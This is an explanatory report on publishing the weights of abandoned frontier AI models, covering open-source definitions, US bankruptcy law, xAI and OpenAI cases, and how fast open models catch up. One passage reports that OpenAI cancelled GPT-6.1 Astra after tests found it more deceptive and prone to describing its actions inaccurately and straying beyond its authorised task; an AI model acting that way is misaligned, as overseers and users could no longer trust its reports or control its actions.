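# Open-weight releases of failed or abandoned frontier AI models: lasting benefits and obsolescence

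## Open weights and the ways a model is abandoned

Once trained, an AI model like the one behind ChatGPT is a very long list of numbers, called weights. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes them as the parameters that set how a model behaves, by adjusting how much each part of its input counts. A developer can keep the weights on its own servers and sell access to the model, or publish them for anyone to download.

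Most debate about publishing model weights concerns models that a company still sells and supports. Developers abandon other models when they go bankrupt, drop a product, or decide not to launch a frontier model (one of the most capable at a given date) that they have trained. Publishing the weights could preserve something useful from a project that may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars, judging by the figures in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). But few people might want the model a year later.

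To train a model, the developer feeds it a vast quantity of text and gradually adjusts its weights until it reproduces the patterns in that text. According to Scott Logic's *The Rise of Open Weights*, nobody needs the text afterwards. The weights and the architecture (the fixed plan of calculations that the weights fit into) are enough to run the model, and running it costs many orders of magnitude less than training it.

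That cost can still be high. According to AI Central's *What “Open-Weight AI” Means*, a model the size of Meta's Llama 4 has hundreds of billions of weights, and its file can reach several hundred gigabytes. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, and RedMonk's *How to Think About Open Weight Models* describes running it on local hardware as impractical. The right to download a frontier model is therefore most useful to people who have a data centre or can rent part of one.

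### What a download allows

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition, under which the release must also include the tokenizer (which cuts text into the units the model reads), a full description of the architecture, and enough code to run the model on any input. A developer that wants people to adopt its model has good reason to supply all of this, but a company in liquidation whose engineers have left might release only the weights, which would be of little use on their own.

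A closed model is available only through the developer's website, app or API (an interface through which other software sends requests). As Michaelov and colleagues point out, the developer may have added hidden instructions, filters, web search or further models between the user's text and the reply, and an outsider cannot tell which of these shaped the answer. Someone with the weights can run the model without these additions, read the probability it assigns to every possible next word, and examine its internal states as it computes.

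They can also change it by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further on new examples. AI Central estimates that a light form of fine-tuning takes hours on a single high-end processor. The Chinese company DeepSeek published its R1 model in January 2025 with Chinese content rules trained into it, so it refused questions about Tiananmen Square, for example. Perplexity, an American search company, fine-tuned the weights to remove or at least reduce the censorship. Some developers let customers fine-tune a closed model on the developer's own servers, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives GPT-5 as an example. Scott Logic therefore slightly overstates the difference when it considers such changes impossible with a closed model, though the developer still decides what training it will accept.

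A downloaded model can also run offline. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) mentions this use for sensitive data that must stay on particular premises and for places without reliable internet.

For an abandoned model, the permanence of a downloaded copy probably matters more than any of this. Hosted models change and disappear. Michaelov and colleagues report that the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 differed by as much as 60% in their scores on a test of whether a number is prime. OpenAI has since withdrawn both of those GPT-3.5 versions, so nobody can repeat the test on them. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to block non-Americans from its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, and the company, faced with the difficulty of screening its users, took both offline, according to Dawn's *US crackdown on top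 AI fuels open-source surge*. A person with a model's weights on their own disk can keep running it despite such changes and withdrawals.

This independence is much of the appeal. *Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026) examines discussions from 2023 to early 2025 on r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run models on their own machines. Members valued reliability, privacy, freedom from a platform's restrictions and the chance to experiment. They also complained of a steep learning curve, and many conceded that closed models did some things better.

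Releasing a model's weights shifts control from the developer to users, who can train the refusals out of the model, and nobody can recall the copies. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can delete a file. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this as a real barrier to casual misusers, but a determined person will find a copy elsewhere. According to Tse and colleagues, a developer can open a closed model at any later date but can never close an open one. OpenAI, for example, withheld GPT-2 in 2019 and published it nine months later. An abandoned model can also be released later if somebody still holds the weights and has the authority to publish them.

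### Why open-weight is not open-source

Most downloadable models are not open source, though people often call them that. Open-source software comes with its source code, so that others can study, alter and rebuild it. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains a widely used definition of open-source software, has extended the idea to AI. Under its Open Source AI Definition, people must be free to use, study, modify and share a system without asking permission. The developer must publish the weights, the complete code for training and running the model, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

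Few well-known models meet the definition. Volunteers tested it on existing models, and according to the Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*, those that passed included Pythia from EleutherAI, OLMo from AI2 and Google's T5. Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed. Missing components and restrictive licences are both obstacles. Meta allowed commercial use of Llama 2, for example, but companies with 700 million or more monthly users had to ask for a special licence. At the other extreme, *OPEN-1B* (2026) presents a training run that outsiders can verify collectively, each checking individual steps.

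The definition lets a developer describe data that it cannot legally share instead of publishing it. The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of “Open Source AI”*, objects that training data is the source code of a neural network, so a definition that lets developers withhold it makes no sense. The Open Source Initiative replies that a stricter rule would exclude fields such as medicine, where the law often forbids sharing data, and would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche. Many users care little about this dispute. On r/LocalLLaMA, Lee and colleagues found purists who insisted on replicability or proper open-source licences, and pragmatists who welcomed any release they could use.

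The case for releasing more than the weights is stronger when a model is abandoned. With the weights alone, people can run and fine-tune the model but cannot rebuild it, and the Open Source Initiative argues that it is hard to find where in training a bias or error came in. Outsiders can ask the developer while it is still in business. After a bankruptcy there may be nobody left who knows, and outsiders would have to rely on any code and information about the data that the company published with the weights.

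### Four ways to abandon a model

An abandoned model is a trained model that its developer has stopped offering, has decided not to launch, or can no longer support. This can happen in four ways.

A model may be abandoned because its developer becomes insolvent. The chatbot company Character.AI filed for bankruptcy protection in 2026, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. A developer may also cancel a product, as OpenAI did with its video generator Sora, whose app closed on April 26, 2026, according to OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*. It may train a model and never launch it. Meta never released the weights of Behemoth, a model in its Llama series, according to RedMonk, which doesn't say how far the training had got. Or it may retire an old model, as OpenAI did with early versions of GPT-3.5.

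What remains for others to use varies from case to case. A company's bankruptcy does not indicate the age or quality of its models, and the company may have no frontier model at all. BetaKit's *Is Character.ai the first AI domino?* reports that Character.AI stopped developing its own models after a deal with Google. Builder.ai, a British startup, was heading for bankruptcy in May 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft-Backed Builder.ai Set for Bankruptcy After Cash Seized* (2025). The Pragmatic Engineer's *Builder.ai did not “fake AI with 700 engineers”* reports that the startup's code generator ran on GPT and Claude. OpenAI and Anthropic own the weights of those models, so Builder.ai's creditors could not have published them.

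A developer that cancels a product may keep using the underlying technology, which gives it a reason to hold on to the weights. When OpenAI was shutting down its Sora video app, it told Engadget that the research team would continue simulation work for robotics (*OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app*, 2026).

Some users of retired models have built software on them. AI Central observed that when Anthropic withdrew two Claude models from its API, every application that called them by name had to move to another model or break. By the time a model is retired, its developer has usually replaced it with a better one, so the demand comes from people who want that particular model. A model that was never launched has no such users, but it may be close to the frontier. That would make it the most promising candidate for release and also the most worrying, since the developer may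 have shelved it because it was dangerous. If the developer shelved it because the results were disappointing, releasing it may bring little benefit.

### When a benefit is lasting

A release brings a lasting benefit if someone uses the model, they had no equally good alternative, and the gain continues after better models exist.

In an invented case, a bankrupt company called Larkfield publishes the weights of its only model in March, and two hundred thousand people download it within a month. One of them works for a law firm, which installs the model to summarise contracts that it may not send to any outside service. The summaries are good, but the firm could have got equally good ones from another open-weight model with the same licence and hardware requirements. In October a better model comes out and the firm switches within the week. Nobody has fine-tuned a new version from the Larkfield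 model, published a finding about it or built anything that depends on it. The other downloaders' experience is much the same, so the release was popular but made no lasting difference.

Now suppose that Larkfield's model had been the only one that handled Welsh well, and that a university had used it to produce a corrected Welsh glossary of legal terms. No other model would have worked as well, and the glossary would remain useful after everyone had deleted Larkfield's.

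Download counts, which developers like to publish, are evidence only of use. Whether users lacked an alternative depends on what they would have done without the release. Researchers make the same comparison for harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines a release's marginal risk as the extent to which it increases risk beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. Added risk and added benefit tend to move together, so anyone who argues that a release adds little danger because similar models are already available has to accept that it probably adds little benefit too.

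The alternative must also be one the user could use. The law firm could not use a stronger closed model, because its contracts are not allowed to leave the building, and a hobbyist with one graphics card could not run Kimi K3.

The last test concerns the benefit of a release, which may last long after people stop using the model. Other researchers can repeat an experiment on a particular version of an open-weight model years later, because they can run the same version. Michaelov and colleagues caution that a developer may update an open-weight model, or the download may disappear, so researchers should record where and when they obtained it and, if they have the resources, store a copy.

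### Three senses of "obsolete"

"Obsolete" can mean that a model is overtaken (better models exist), disused (people have stopped using it) or undercut (newer models do the same work more cheaply).

An overtaken model may still do everything its users need. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite measure of capability, RedMonk found Kimi K3 behind the closed models Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and comparable to Opus 4.8, an older closed model. RedMonk's analysts think the gap between the older and newer closed models is unimportant for many tasks, and that what matters is whether a model is good enough. If they are right, the date a better model appears is a poor guide to when a released model stops being useful.

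Whether people stop using a model depends on their habits as much as on the model. Lee and colleagues cite earlier research that describes users of open models as nomads, who move on whenever a new model beats the one they have. People can also stop using a model for reasons unrelated to its quality. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 were Anthropic's most powerful models in June 2026, but the public could not use either while they were offline. A developer can end all use of a closed model at once by switching it off, but can't do this with an open-weight model, which people stop using one by one.

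Cost is the least visible of the three, because the download is free. GPT-3, from 2020, has 175 billion weights. In February 2023 Meta released a 13-billion-weight version of LLaMA that beat GPT-3 on many benchmarks, as Scott Logic recounts. The computation behind each word grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights, so the newer model could do much of the same work with less than a tenth of the computation. If OpenAI had published GPT-3's weights that spring, anyone who ran them for everyday tasks would have overpaid, but a historian of AI studying how GPT-3 behaved would have had no cheaper substitute.

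## What happens to the weights when a project ends

If an abandoned model's developer survives, its managers decide whether to publish the weights, and they may still have plans for the model. If the developer goes bankrupt, that decision passes to people who must act for its creditors. US courts have hardly begun to deal with bankrupt AI companies, so lawyers mostly reason from older cases. There is a short record of what surviving developers have done with abandoned models.

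### An insolvency, step by step

Suppose that Larkfield, the invented company from the previous section, files for bankruptcy in the United States. It trained its model partly on an archive licensed from a newspaper, and it rents its computers from a cloud provider. Under chapter 11 of the Bankruptcy Code, its managers would normally stay in charge while they reorganised or sold the business, and lawyers would call the company a debtor in possession. Under chapter 7, a trustee would take over and sell its assets.

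The filing creates an estate, the pool of property available to pay creditors. According to Morgan Lewis' *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI* (2026), the estate includes, under section 541 of the Code, virtually every legal or equitable interest the company held on the day it filed. Larkfield trained its own weights, so they would almost certainly be included. But bankruptcy does not enlarge anyone's rights, so the newspaper archive enters the estate only as a licence, with all its restrictions, and the computers only as a rental contract.

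Many AI companies own much less than Larkfield. *AI Assets in Bankruptcy*, by Chafetz, Mushahwar and colleagues, discusses two types of these companies. Some have fine-tuned another firm's closed model, so they control the fine-tuned version but only license the underlying model. Others use someone else's model through an API and have only a contractual right of access. The article deliberately excludes companies that both develop and provide their own model, which is the case that matters most for a frontier release. Such a company presumably has a stronger claim to its weights than the other two types, but the legal commentary covers this case less.

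Section 365 governs executory contracts, under which both sides still owe something. The company may keep such a contract ("assume" it), transfer it to a buyer ("assign" it) or drop it ("reject" it), and it can usually ignore a clause that forbids the transfer. According to Morgan Lewis, however, the clause still holds if law outside bankruptcy excuses the other party from dealing with a new party, and courts have applied this exception to non-exclusive licences of intellectual property. Larkfield's licence to the newspaper archive may well be such a licence.

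Courts disagree about whether a company may even keep such a licence. In the Third, Fourth, Ninth and Eleventh Circuits, a company that could not lawfully transfer the licence cannot keep it without the licensor's consent, even if it never meant to transfer it. The First and Fifth Circuits forbid keeping it only when the company actually intends a transfer. The bankruptcy court for the Southern District of New York lets a debtor in possession keep the licence but not assign it, and lets a trustee do neither. The newspaper could therefore end Larkfield's use of the archive if Larkfield filed in Delaware (Third Circuit) or California (Ninth Circuit), even though Larkfield only wanted to carry on as before, but probably not if it filed in Boston (First Circuit).

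The last step is usually a sale. Under certain conditions, Section 363 allows a company to sell assets "free and clear", meaning the buyer takes them without the debts and claims attached to them. A Section 363 sale is also faster than a sale outside bankruptcy. But the company can sell only what belongs to the estate, and Chafetz and colleagues warn that AI businesses may discover they have little to sell. Whoever bought Larkfield's weights could probably run the model, but would need a new agreement with the newspaper to train it again on the same archive.

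### Why a trustee rarely gives weights away

The Bankruptcy Code requires a chapter 7 trustee to turn the estate into money. Publishing the weights raises no money and leaves little chance of selling them, because a buyer will pay little for a file that anyone can download.

Secrecy matters more because other legal protection is doubtful. The Code's definition of intellectual property includes trade secrets, patented inventions and copyrighted works, but only as far as other laws protect them. Morgan Lewis explains that copyright may not cover purely AI-generated material without enough human authorship, and that a patent needs a human inventor. The firm is writing mainly about the output of AI systems, but weights raise a similar difficulty because a training program computes them and no person writes them. If copyright doesn't cover the weights, a company's best protection may be trade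 secret law, which covers information that is valuable because it is secret. A trustee who published the weights would permanently destroy that protection.

Creditors could also object, because section 363 requires notice and a hearing before a trustee disposes of property outside the ordinary course of business. A lender might object most strongly. Companies in chapter 11 often borrow against substantially all their assets, according to Chafetz and colleagues. A lender with a claim on the weights would be unlikely to agree to give them away.

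A university or foundation could still buy the weights to publish them, and creditors would have no reason to object if its bid was the highest. A competitor could also buy them and keep them private. If nobody bids, section 554 lets the trustee abandon property worth little to the estate, which generally means handing it back to the bankrupt company. By then the company may have no staff left to publish the model, and the files may disappear once it stops paying for storage. A developer could guard against this while still solvent, for example by leaving a copy with an escrow agent.

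### Licensed and personal training data

A model's training data can hinder a sale or release long after training ends. Some data licences restrict the commercial use of anything the licensee develops from the data. Chafetz and colleagues report that courts have not yet directly addressed such clauses in the context of AI training. If its licence contained one, the newspaper could argue that the restriction covered Larkfield's weights because they were trained on its archive.

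A buyer can cope with that risk by offering less or by paying the newspaper for its consent. A public release allows no such bargaining, because the people who download the model have no agreement with the newspaper and most will never know that it exists. The trustee would take a legal risk on the estate's behalf and get nothing in return.

Personal data makes publication even harder. Where a company's assets contain information about identifiable people, the court may appoint a privacy ombudsman, and Chafetz and colleagues expect this to matter most in health care and in cases involving large employers. A single buyer can promise to follow the bankrupt company's privacy policy, but publishing the weights allows no similar safeguard, because language models sometimes repeat passages from their training data and nobody can recall the copies. The problem would be especially serious for a chatbot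 company that had fine-tuned its model on private conversations.

### What the Builder.ai case settled

Builder.ai is the example lawyers usually cite, but its bankruptcy settled very little about how courts will treat AI assets. Morgan Lewis finds that virtually no bankruptcies have shown this, and that Builder.ai's centered on alleged fraud, business failure and "AI washing", or exaggerating what a company's AI can do. Chafetz and colleagues conclude from the case that bankruptcy lawyers should bring in technical experts early to check whether the AI is genuine and whether the company owns it.

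Those checks would have been useful, but they have little to do with what happens to a frontier model. Builder.ai did not own the models that its code generator depended on, so the court did not have to decide who may sell or publish such weights. It is also unsettled whether weights count as intellectual property under the Code and whether a data licence can restrict their sale.

The two articles cite the case differently. Morgan Lewis cites it as *In re Engineer.ai Corp.*, No. 25-10984, filed in Delaware on June 2, 2025, while Chafetz and colleagues cite it as *In re Builder.ai Global Inc.*, No. 25-10842, filed in the same court on June 15. Courts number their cases in order, so a lower number with a later date suggests that at least one of the citations is wrong.

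### The record outside bankruptcy

The six models below are examples of what surviving developers have done with the weights. Most of the Grok dates come from systems-analysis.ru's *Grok (xAI)*, an unofficial wiki, and the size of Grok 2.5 comes from the copy of xAI's *Grok 2* page on Dell's platform. The figures for Behemoth are the ones Meta announced.

| Model | Size | Dates | Licence | Outcome |
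|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-1 | 314 billion weights | Launch November 2023; weights March 2024 | Apache 2.0 | Open-weight |
| Grok 2.5 | 269.5 billion weights | Launch August 2024; weights August 2025 | xAI Community License | Open-weight |
| Grok 3 | Undisclosed | Launch February 2025; weights due about February 2026; end of API access May 2026 | Proprietary | No release, despite a promise |
| Sora 2 | Undisclosed | Launch September 2025; end of app April 2026; scheduled end of API September 2026 | Proprietary | No release, despite a user's request |
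| GPT-6.1 Astra | Undisclosed | Planned launch October 2026; cancellation September 2026 | None | No launch or release |
| Llama 4 Behemoth | About 2 trillion weights | Announcement April 2025 | None | No release |

Both open-weight models came from xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023. It published Grok-1 on March 17, 2024, little more than four months after launching its Grok chatbot, and announced Grok-1.5 eleven days later. The Grok-1 files take up 318 GB, according to xAI's *grok-1* page. They contain the base model from before xAI trained it to hold a conversation, so people who wanted a chatbot had to do that training themselves.

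In August 2025 Musk announced that xAI had published Grok 2.5, which he called "our best model last year" (Deccan Chronicle, *Elon Musk’s xAI Open-Sources Grok 2.5*). On its own page, the company calls the model Grok 2 and dates its training and use to 2024, so the release delay was probably between eight months and a year. xAI had launched Grok 4 the month before. This time the company published the version trained for conversation. The download is about 500 GB, and users need eight graphics processors, each with more than 40 GB of memory, according to xAI's *Grok 2* page.

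Musk called the model open source, but it falls well short of the Open Source Initiative's definition. The European Open Source AI Index's *Grok 2* (2026) found the weights and some instructions for running them, but no training code, no information on the training data and no paper.

Musk also said in August 2025 that Grok 3 would follow in about six months. Jiang's *Elon Musk's xAI joins open-source AI race against China* reported this more firmly, as a release within six months. In February 2026, when the model was due, someone asked Musk on X about making it openly available and he replied "Yes". The reply only repeated the pledge, although TechBriefly's *Elon Musk confirms xAI will open source Grok 3 model* (2026) treats the pledge as fulfilled.

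The weights do not seem to have been released since. xAI's *Grok Model Retirement on May 15, 2026* announced that the company's API would stop serving Grok 3 and redirect requests to Grok 4.3. The wiki still described the model as proprietary in July. LLM Reference's *Grok 3*, an entry recent enough to recommend Grok 4.7, lists the weights as "Not released". Grok 3 is therefore an abandoned model that its developer has twice said it would publish. SpaceX acquired xAI in the month the release was due, but there is no evidence that this caused the delay.

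### What the xAI licence allows

xAI published Grok-1 under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that lets anyone use, change and sell the material and that the licensor cannot revoke at will. The licence that xAI (2025) wrote for Grok 2.5 is much narrower. In the version of November 4, 2025, it permits research and non-commercial use, and commercial use by companies that follow xAI's acceptable use policy. It is also revocable. A person whose licence ends must stop using the model and delete every copy, along with any derivatives. xAI could not easily enforce this against someone with a copy at home, but a company with customers and auditors would have to take it seriously.

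The AI engineer Tim Kellogg complained of "anti-competitive terms", according to Deccan Chronicle. He may have meant a rule like the one in the November version that forbids using the model, its derivatives or its outputs to train or improve other general-purpose AI models. Users may still fine-tune Grok 2.5 itself. The ban on using outputs seems to conflict with a later clause, under which the agreement does not restrict any use of them, but a cautious company would probably assume that the ban applies.

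Another clause ends the licence of anyone who sues claiming that the model infringes a patent or copyright, unless they are responding to a lawsuit against them. A publisher that downloaded Grok 2.5 to check whether the model reproduced its books would lose permission to use the model as soon as it sued.

The licence could also cause trouble if a licensee goes bankrupt. It is non-exclusive, and the licensee may not transfer it without xAI's written consent. A startup that built its product on Grok 2.5 and then failed might be unable under section 365 to pass the licence to a buyer. xAI, however, may transfer the agreement to a new owner, which would presumably acquire the power to revoke it.

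These terms may have discouraged people from building on the model. xAI's page has shown 9,066 downloads in a month, seven fine-tuned versions and no company offering to run it as a service. The model's age and hardware requirements could explain those figures just as well.

### Why developers keep weights they no longer sell

A developer may still want to use the model. OpenAI's cancellation of Sora is the clearest example. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* reports that the company wanted to narrow its focus and save the large amount of computing power Sora used. Downloads of the app had fallen 45% by January 2026, after a faster start than ChatGPT's. A deal for Disney to invest $1 billion in OpenAI and license more than 200 characters to it also collapsed before any money changed hands.

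These are reasons to stop running Sora, but they don't explain why OpenAI kept the weights private, since people who downloaded the model would have run it on their own computers. The research team's continuing work on simulation for robotics is a better explanation. A model that generates plausible video has learned something about how objects move, so OpenAI may have seen Sora's weights as a starting point for that work.

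In a post on OpenAI's community forum, *Release Sora 2 open weights before shutdown*, a user asked for the full model or a smaller version so that artists and small studios could keep the workflows they had built around it. Two people who replied were unsure how useful a release would be. One suspected that other models had already superseded Sora, and the other wondered whether home computers could run it.

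Trade secrets are another motive for withholding weights, and they can still matter after a model is retired. Anyone with the weights can learn a good deal about the model's design. According to systems-analysis.ru, Grok-1 and Grok 2.5 both have 64 layers and eight "experts" (parallel parts of the network), two of which process each piece of text. Someone who studied Grok-1 in March 2024 would therefore have known several features of the model that xAI launched that August. xAI has never disclosed the size or full design of Grok 3, and releasing its weights might reveal something to competitors about the models xAI sells now.

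Publication can also expose a developer to legal claims over training data or over what users do with the model. xAI tries to limit this risk through its licence, which offers the model without warranty, makes users responsible for clearing other people's rights, and caps xAI's total liability at $100. These terms bind only the people who accept them, so a novelist who never downloaded the model could still sue. The risk may be greater for a video generator, because OpenAI can block a film character on its own servers but could not do so if the model ran on other people's computers.

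OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, citing safety. It had meant the model to succeed GPT-6 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex, and to handle harder tasks with less human help. *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the new model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes described its actions inaccurately. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was less lazy but did not quite meet the company's standard for staying within its authorised task and telling users about its work.

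A company that will not offer such a model even on its own servers, where it can monitor the model and switch it off, is very unlikely to publish the weights. OpenAI said it would work on making its next models safer instead. It could train those models from the same weights, which would be another reason to keep the weights private. Safety is a less convincing explanation for withholding the weights of Grok 3, which xAI sold to the public for over a year.

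Meta's reasons for holding back Behemoth are less clear. If the model was disappointing, Meta may have wanted to keep outsiders from measuring how far it fell short.

### Do only successful companies release old models?

The two Grok releases suggest that weights come mostly from companies that survived and moved on to something better. TechBriefly similarly says that xAI releases the previous generation once a newer one is stable. The evidence that these companies survived is stronger than the evidence that they had moved on.

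Companies that stopped competing at the frontier have published models, but usually as part of their ordinary business. The American startup Adept released two small models, Persimmon-8B and Fuyu-8B, in the autumn of 2023. Amazon hired Adept's chief executive and several colleagues the following June, and Adept seems never to have made its larger model, Fuyu-Heavy, available for download. Stability AI, the British company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, kept publishing weights through a financial crisis in 2024, but it had done so since 2022, and new investors rescued it.

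The closest example of a farewell release is Pharia-1, a model with 7 billion weights that Germany's Aleph Alpha published for research and education in August 2024, as it was turning away from competing on large language models. However, Pharia-1 was a small new model, and Aleph Alpha stayed in business.

Whether a developer has moved on from a model is a poor predictor of whether it will release the weights. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3 shortly after the model's debut, when the company's own tests placed it close to the best closed models, according to Digital Trends' *China’s Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download*. xAI has moved well beyond Grok 3 without publishing its weights. Whether the developer expects to gain from a release may matter more. xAI published Grok 2.5 soon after OpenAI released two open-weight models, so xAI may have wanted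 to keep up. A company in liquidation lacks that incentive because it no longer has a reputation to build.

Hardly any company with its own frontier model has gone bankrupt, so the lack of releases from bankrupt developers is weak evidence about what a trustee would do. The trustee's legal duty to raise money for creditors is stronger evidence, because it would apply even in the first such case.

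## How soon better open models appear

If a developer or trustee publishes an abandoned frontier model, how long it stays ahead of other downloadable models depends mostly on the open lag, the number of months by which the best open-weight model trails the best closed one. Most recent estimates of the lag fall between three and seven months. A developer that published a frontier model immediately could therefore expect it to lead for a few months, but a model held back for a year will probably be behind when it is released.

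### How Epoch AI measures the lag

The research group Epoch AI combines AI models' scores on many benchmarks (standard tests) into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 scored about 126 in March 2023, and GPT-5 scored about 150 in August 2025. On a chart of scores over time, the best closed models form one rising line and the best open-weight models form another, usually below it. The horizontal distance between the lines is the lag in months, and the vertical distance is the gap in points.

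Between January 2023 and October 2025, open models trailed the best closed models by an average of 3.5 months (90% confidence interval 1.1 to 5.3 months) and about 7 points. The lag varied widely. DeepSeek-V2 caught up with GPT-4 only after about 14 months, but in the summer of 2024 Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI released o1-mini that September.

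For January to May 2026, Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged closed ones by 4 months, with a gap of 8 points. This time it calculated a lag for each day. It took the open-weight model with the highest score so far and counted the days since the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. To judge significance, it recalculated the index many times on random resamples of the benchmark results, and it treated an open model as level with a closed one if the open model won at least 5% of these comparisons.

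The lag in months seems too short for the gap in points. The frontier has recently risen by 14 to 15 points a year on this index, so a 3-month lag should mean a gap of less than 4 points, and a 7-point gap should mean a lag of about six months. The allowance for error probably explains most of the difference. Epoch AI can count an open model as level while its score is still several points lower, which shortens the lag, but the gap in points is a plain average with no such allowance. If Epoch AI required the open model's score to be strictly higher, the lag for 2026 would grow from four months to six. An 8-point gap corresponds to between six and seven months, so the two measures would then nearly agree.

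Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 shows the effect on a single model. It scored 151.6 at its release in April 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, scored 153.5, so on a strict reading Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind. But the two-point difference may well be within the error, in which case the two models count as level and the lag is shorter. A fair estimate is thus that open models take four months to roughly match a frontier model and six months to outscore it.

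### The lag on other tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has measured how far leading open-weight models lag behind the frontier in hacking and other cyber skills. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) puts the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

AISI gave the models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and some longer simulated attacks on computer networks. One attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. In the 32-step attack, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older than GLM-5.2. AISI treats the simulated attacks as weaker evidence because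 it has fewer of them.

CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also tested GLM-5.2 and judged that it was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June 2026. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a personal project by yaroslavvb (2026), compares models on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index.

| Test of GLM-5.2 | Closed model with similar results | Lag |
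|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (yaroslavvb) | GPT-5.4, March 2026 | 3.4 months |
| Short cyber tasks (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 months |
| Cyber tests (CAISI) | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 months |
| All tests together (CAISI) | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 6 months |
| Simulated network attack (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Just under 7 months |

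The estimates for this model differ by a factor of two because they use different tests. The lag is also not consistently longer in any one field. CAISI found GLM-5.2 closer to the frontier on cyber tasks than overall, but Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of 6 to 7 months on cyber capabilities in October 2026, compared with the overall lag of 4 months it reported that spring. It also reports a lag of about 7 months on a test in which models reason about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

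Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, estimated that open-weight models are 4.4 months behind the frontier, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind frontier US*. It compared the length of tasks that models can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. Mozilla campaigns for open models, but its figure is close to Epoch's.

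### How long an abandoned model could lead

We can use the open lag, L, to estimate how long an abandoned model would be the best one available for download. Suppose the developer completes the model when it is g months behind the frontier and publishes the weights d months later.

On the day of its completion, the model is as capable as the frontier was g months earlier. Open models reach any given level L months after the frontier does, so they will reach this one L − g months after the model's completion. By then the developer has used up d months by waiting. The time left is:

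**months as the best open model = L − g − d**

A negative result means other open models had passed the abandoned one before its release. The formula omits the frontier's speed because the lag and the model's distance from the frontier are both already measured in months.

If a developer completes a frontier model, cancels the project and publishes the weights the same day, a lag of 4 months means the model leads other open models for 4 months. It leads for about 6 months on the strict measure, which requires a rival to score higher.

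If a model was 1 month behind the frontier and its developer needs 2 months to decide and prepare the files, the model will lead other open models for 4 − 1 − 2 = 1 month. A bankruptcy could easily delay the release longer. If the court took more than four months to approve a sale to a foundation that wanted to publish the weights, even a model that had matched the frontier on the day of the filing would be behind the best open models when it was released.

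The third case is Grok 2.5, which xAI published about 12 months after its launch, when L was about 3. If the model matched the frontier at launch, the result is 3 − 0 − 12 = −9, so open models should have passed it about nine months before xAI published it. If it was behind the frontier at launch, they should have passed it even earlier.

A model that its developer never launched could do better than any of these. If it was more capable than anything on sale, g is negative. A shelved model that was 2 months ahead of the frontier would lead other open models for about 6 months if its developer released it immediately.

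### Grok 2.5 against the dated scores

Epoch AI's October 2025 scores were 130.3 for Grok 2 and 132.3 for DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model dated December 26, 2024. That date is about eight months before xAI published Grok 2.5, so the nine-month estimate was off by about one month.

The score is for a December 2024 version of Grok 2, which explains the missing month. OpenAI's o1-preview had passed that score in September, so this version was 3 months behind the frontier, and xAI released the weights about 8 months after it. The formula then gives 3 − 3 − 8 = −8, which agrees with the date of DeepSeek-V3. The agreement is partly luck, because the lag is uncertain, and a difference of two points might be within the error of the index. But by August 2025 a clearly better open model was available, an updated DeepSeek-R1 from that May, which scored 139.6, more than nine points above Grok 2.

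If Musk had kept his promise to publish Grok 3 around February 2026, it too would have been behind an existing open model. Grok 3 scored 138.0, and the same version of DeepSeek-R1 had beaten that score almost nine months earlier, in May 2025.

### What the formula assumes

The lag has varied, although the formula treats it as steady. Mozilla's figures, as reported in Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*, put closed models 8 percentage points ahead in January 2024 and half a point ahead that August. The lead was close to zero when DeepSeek-R1 appeared, and by July 2026 it was back to 3.3 points. An abandoned frontier model released in early 2025 might have had no lead over other open models.

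Extending a recent trend is also unsafe. In mid-2026, Doubleword's *Prediction* (2026), a company blog post, fitted a straight line to open models' lag on one benchmark and projected that it would reach zero around December 3, 2026. The post warned, half in jest, against relying on a single benchmark. On that date, a tracker run by the engineer Sebastian Raschka showed the best open model 93 days behind, according to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*.

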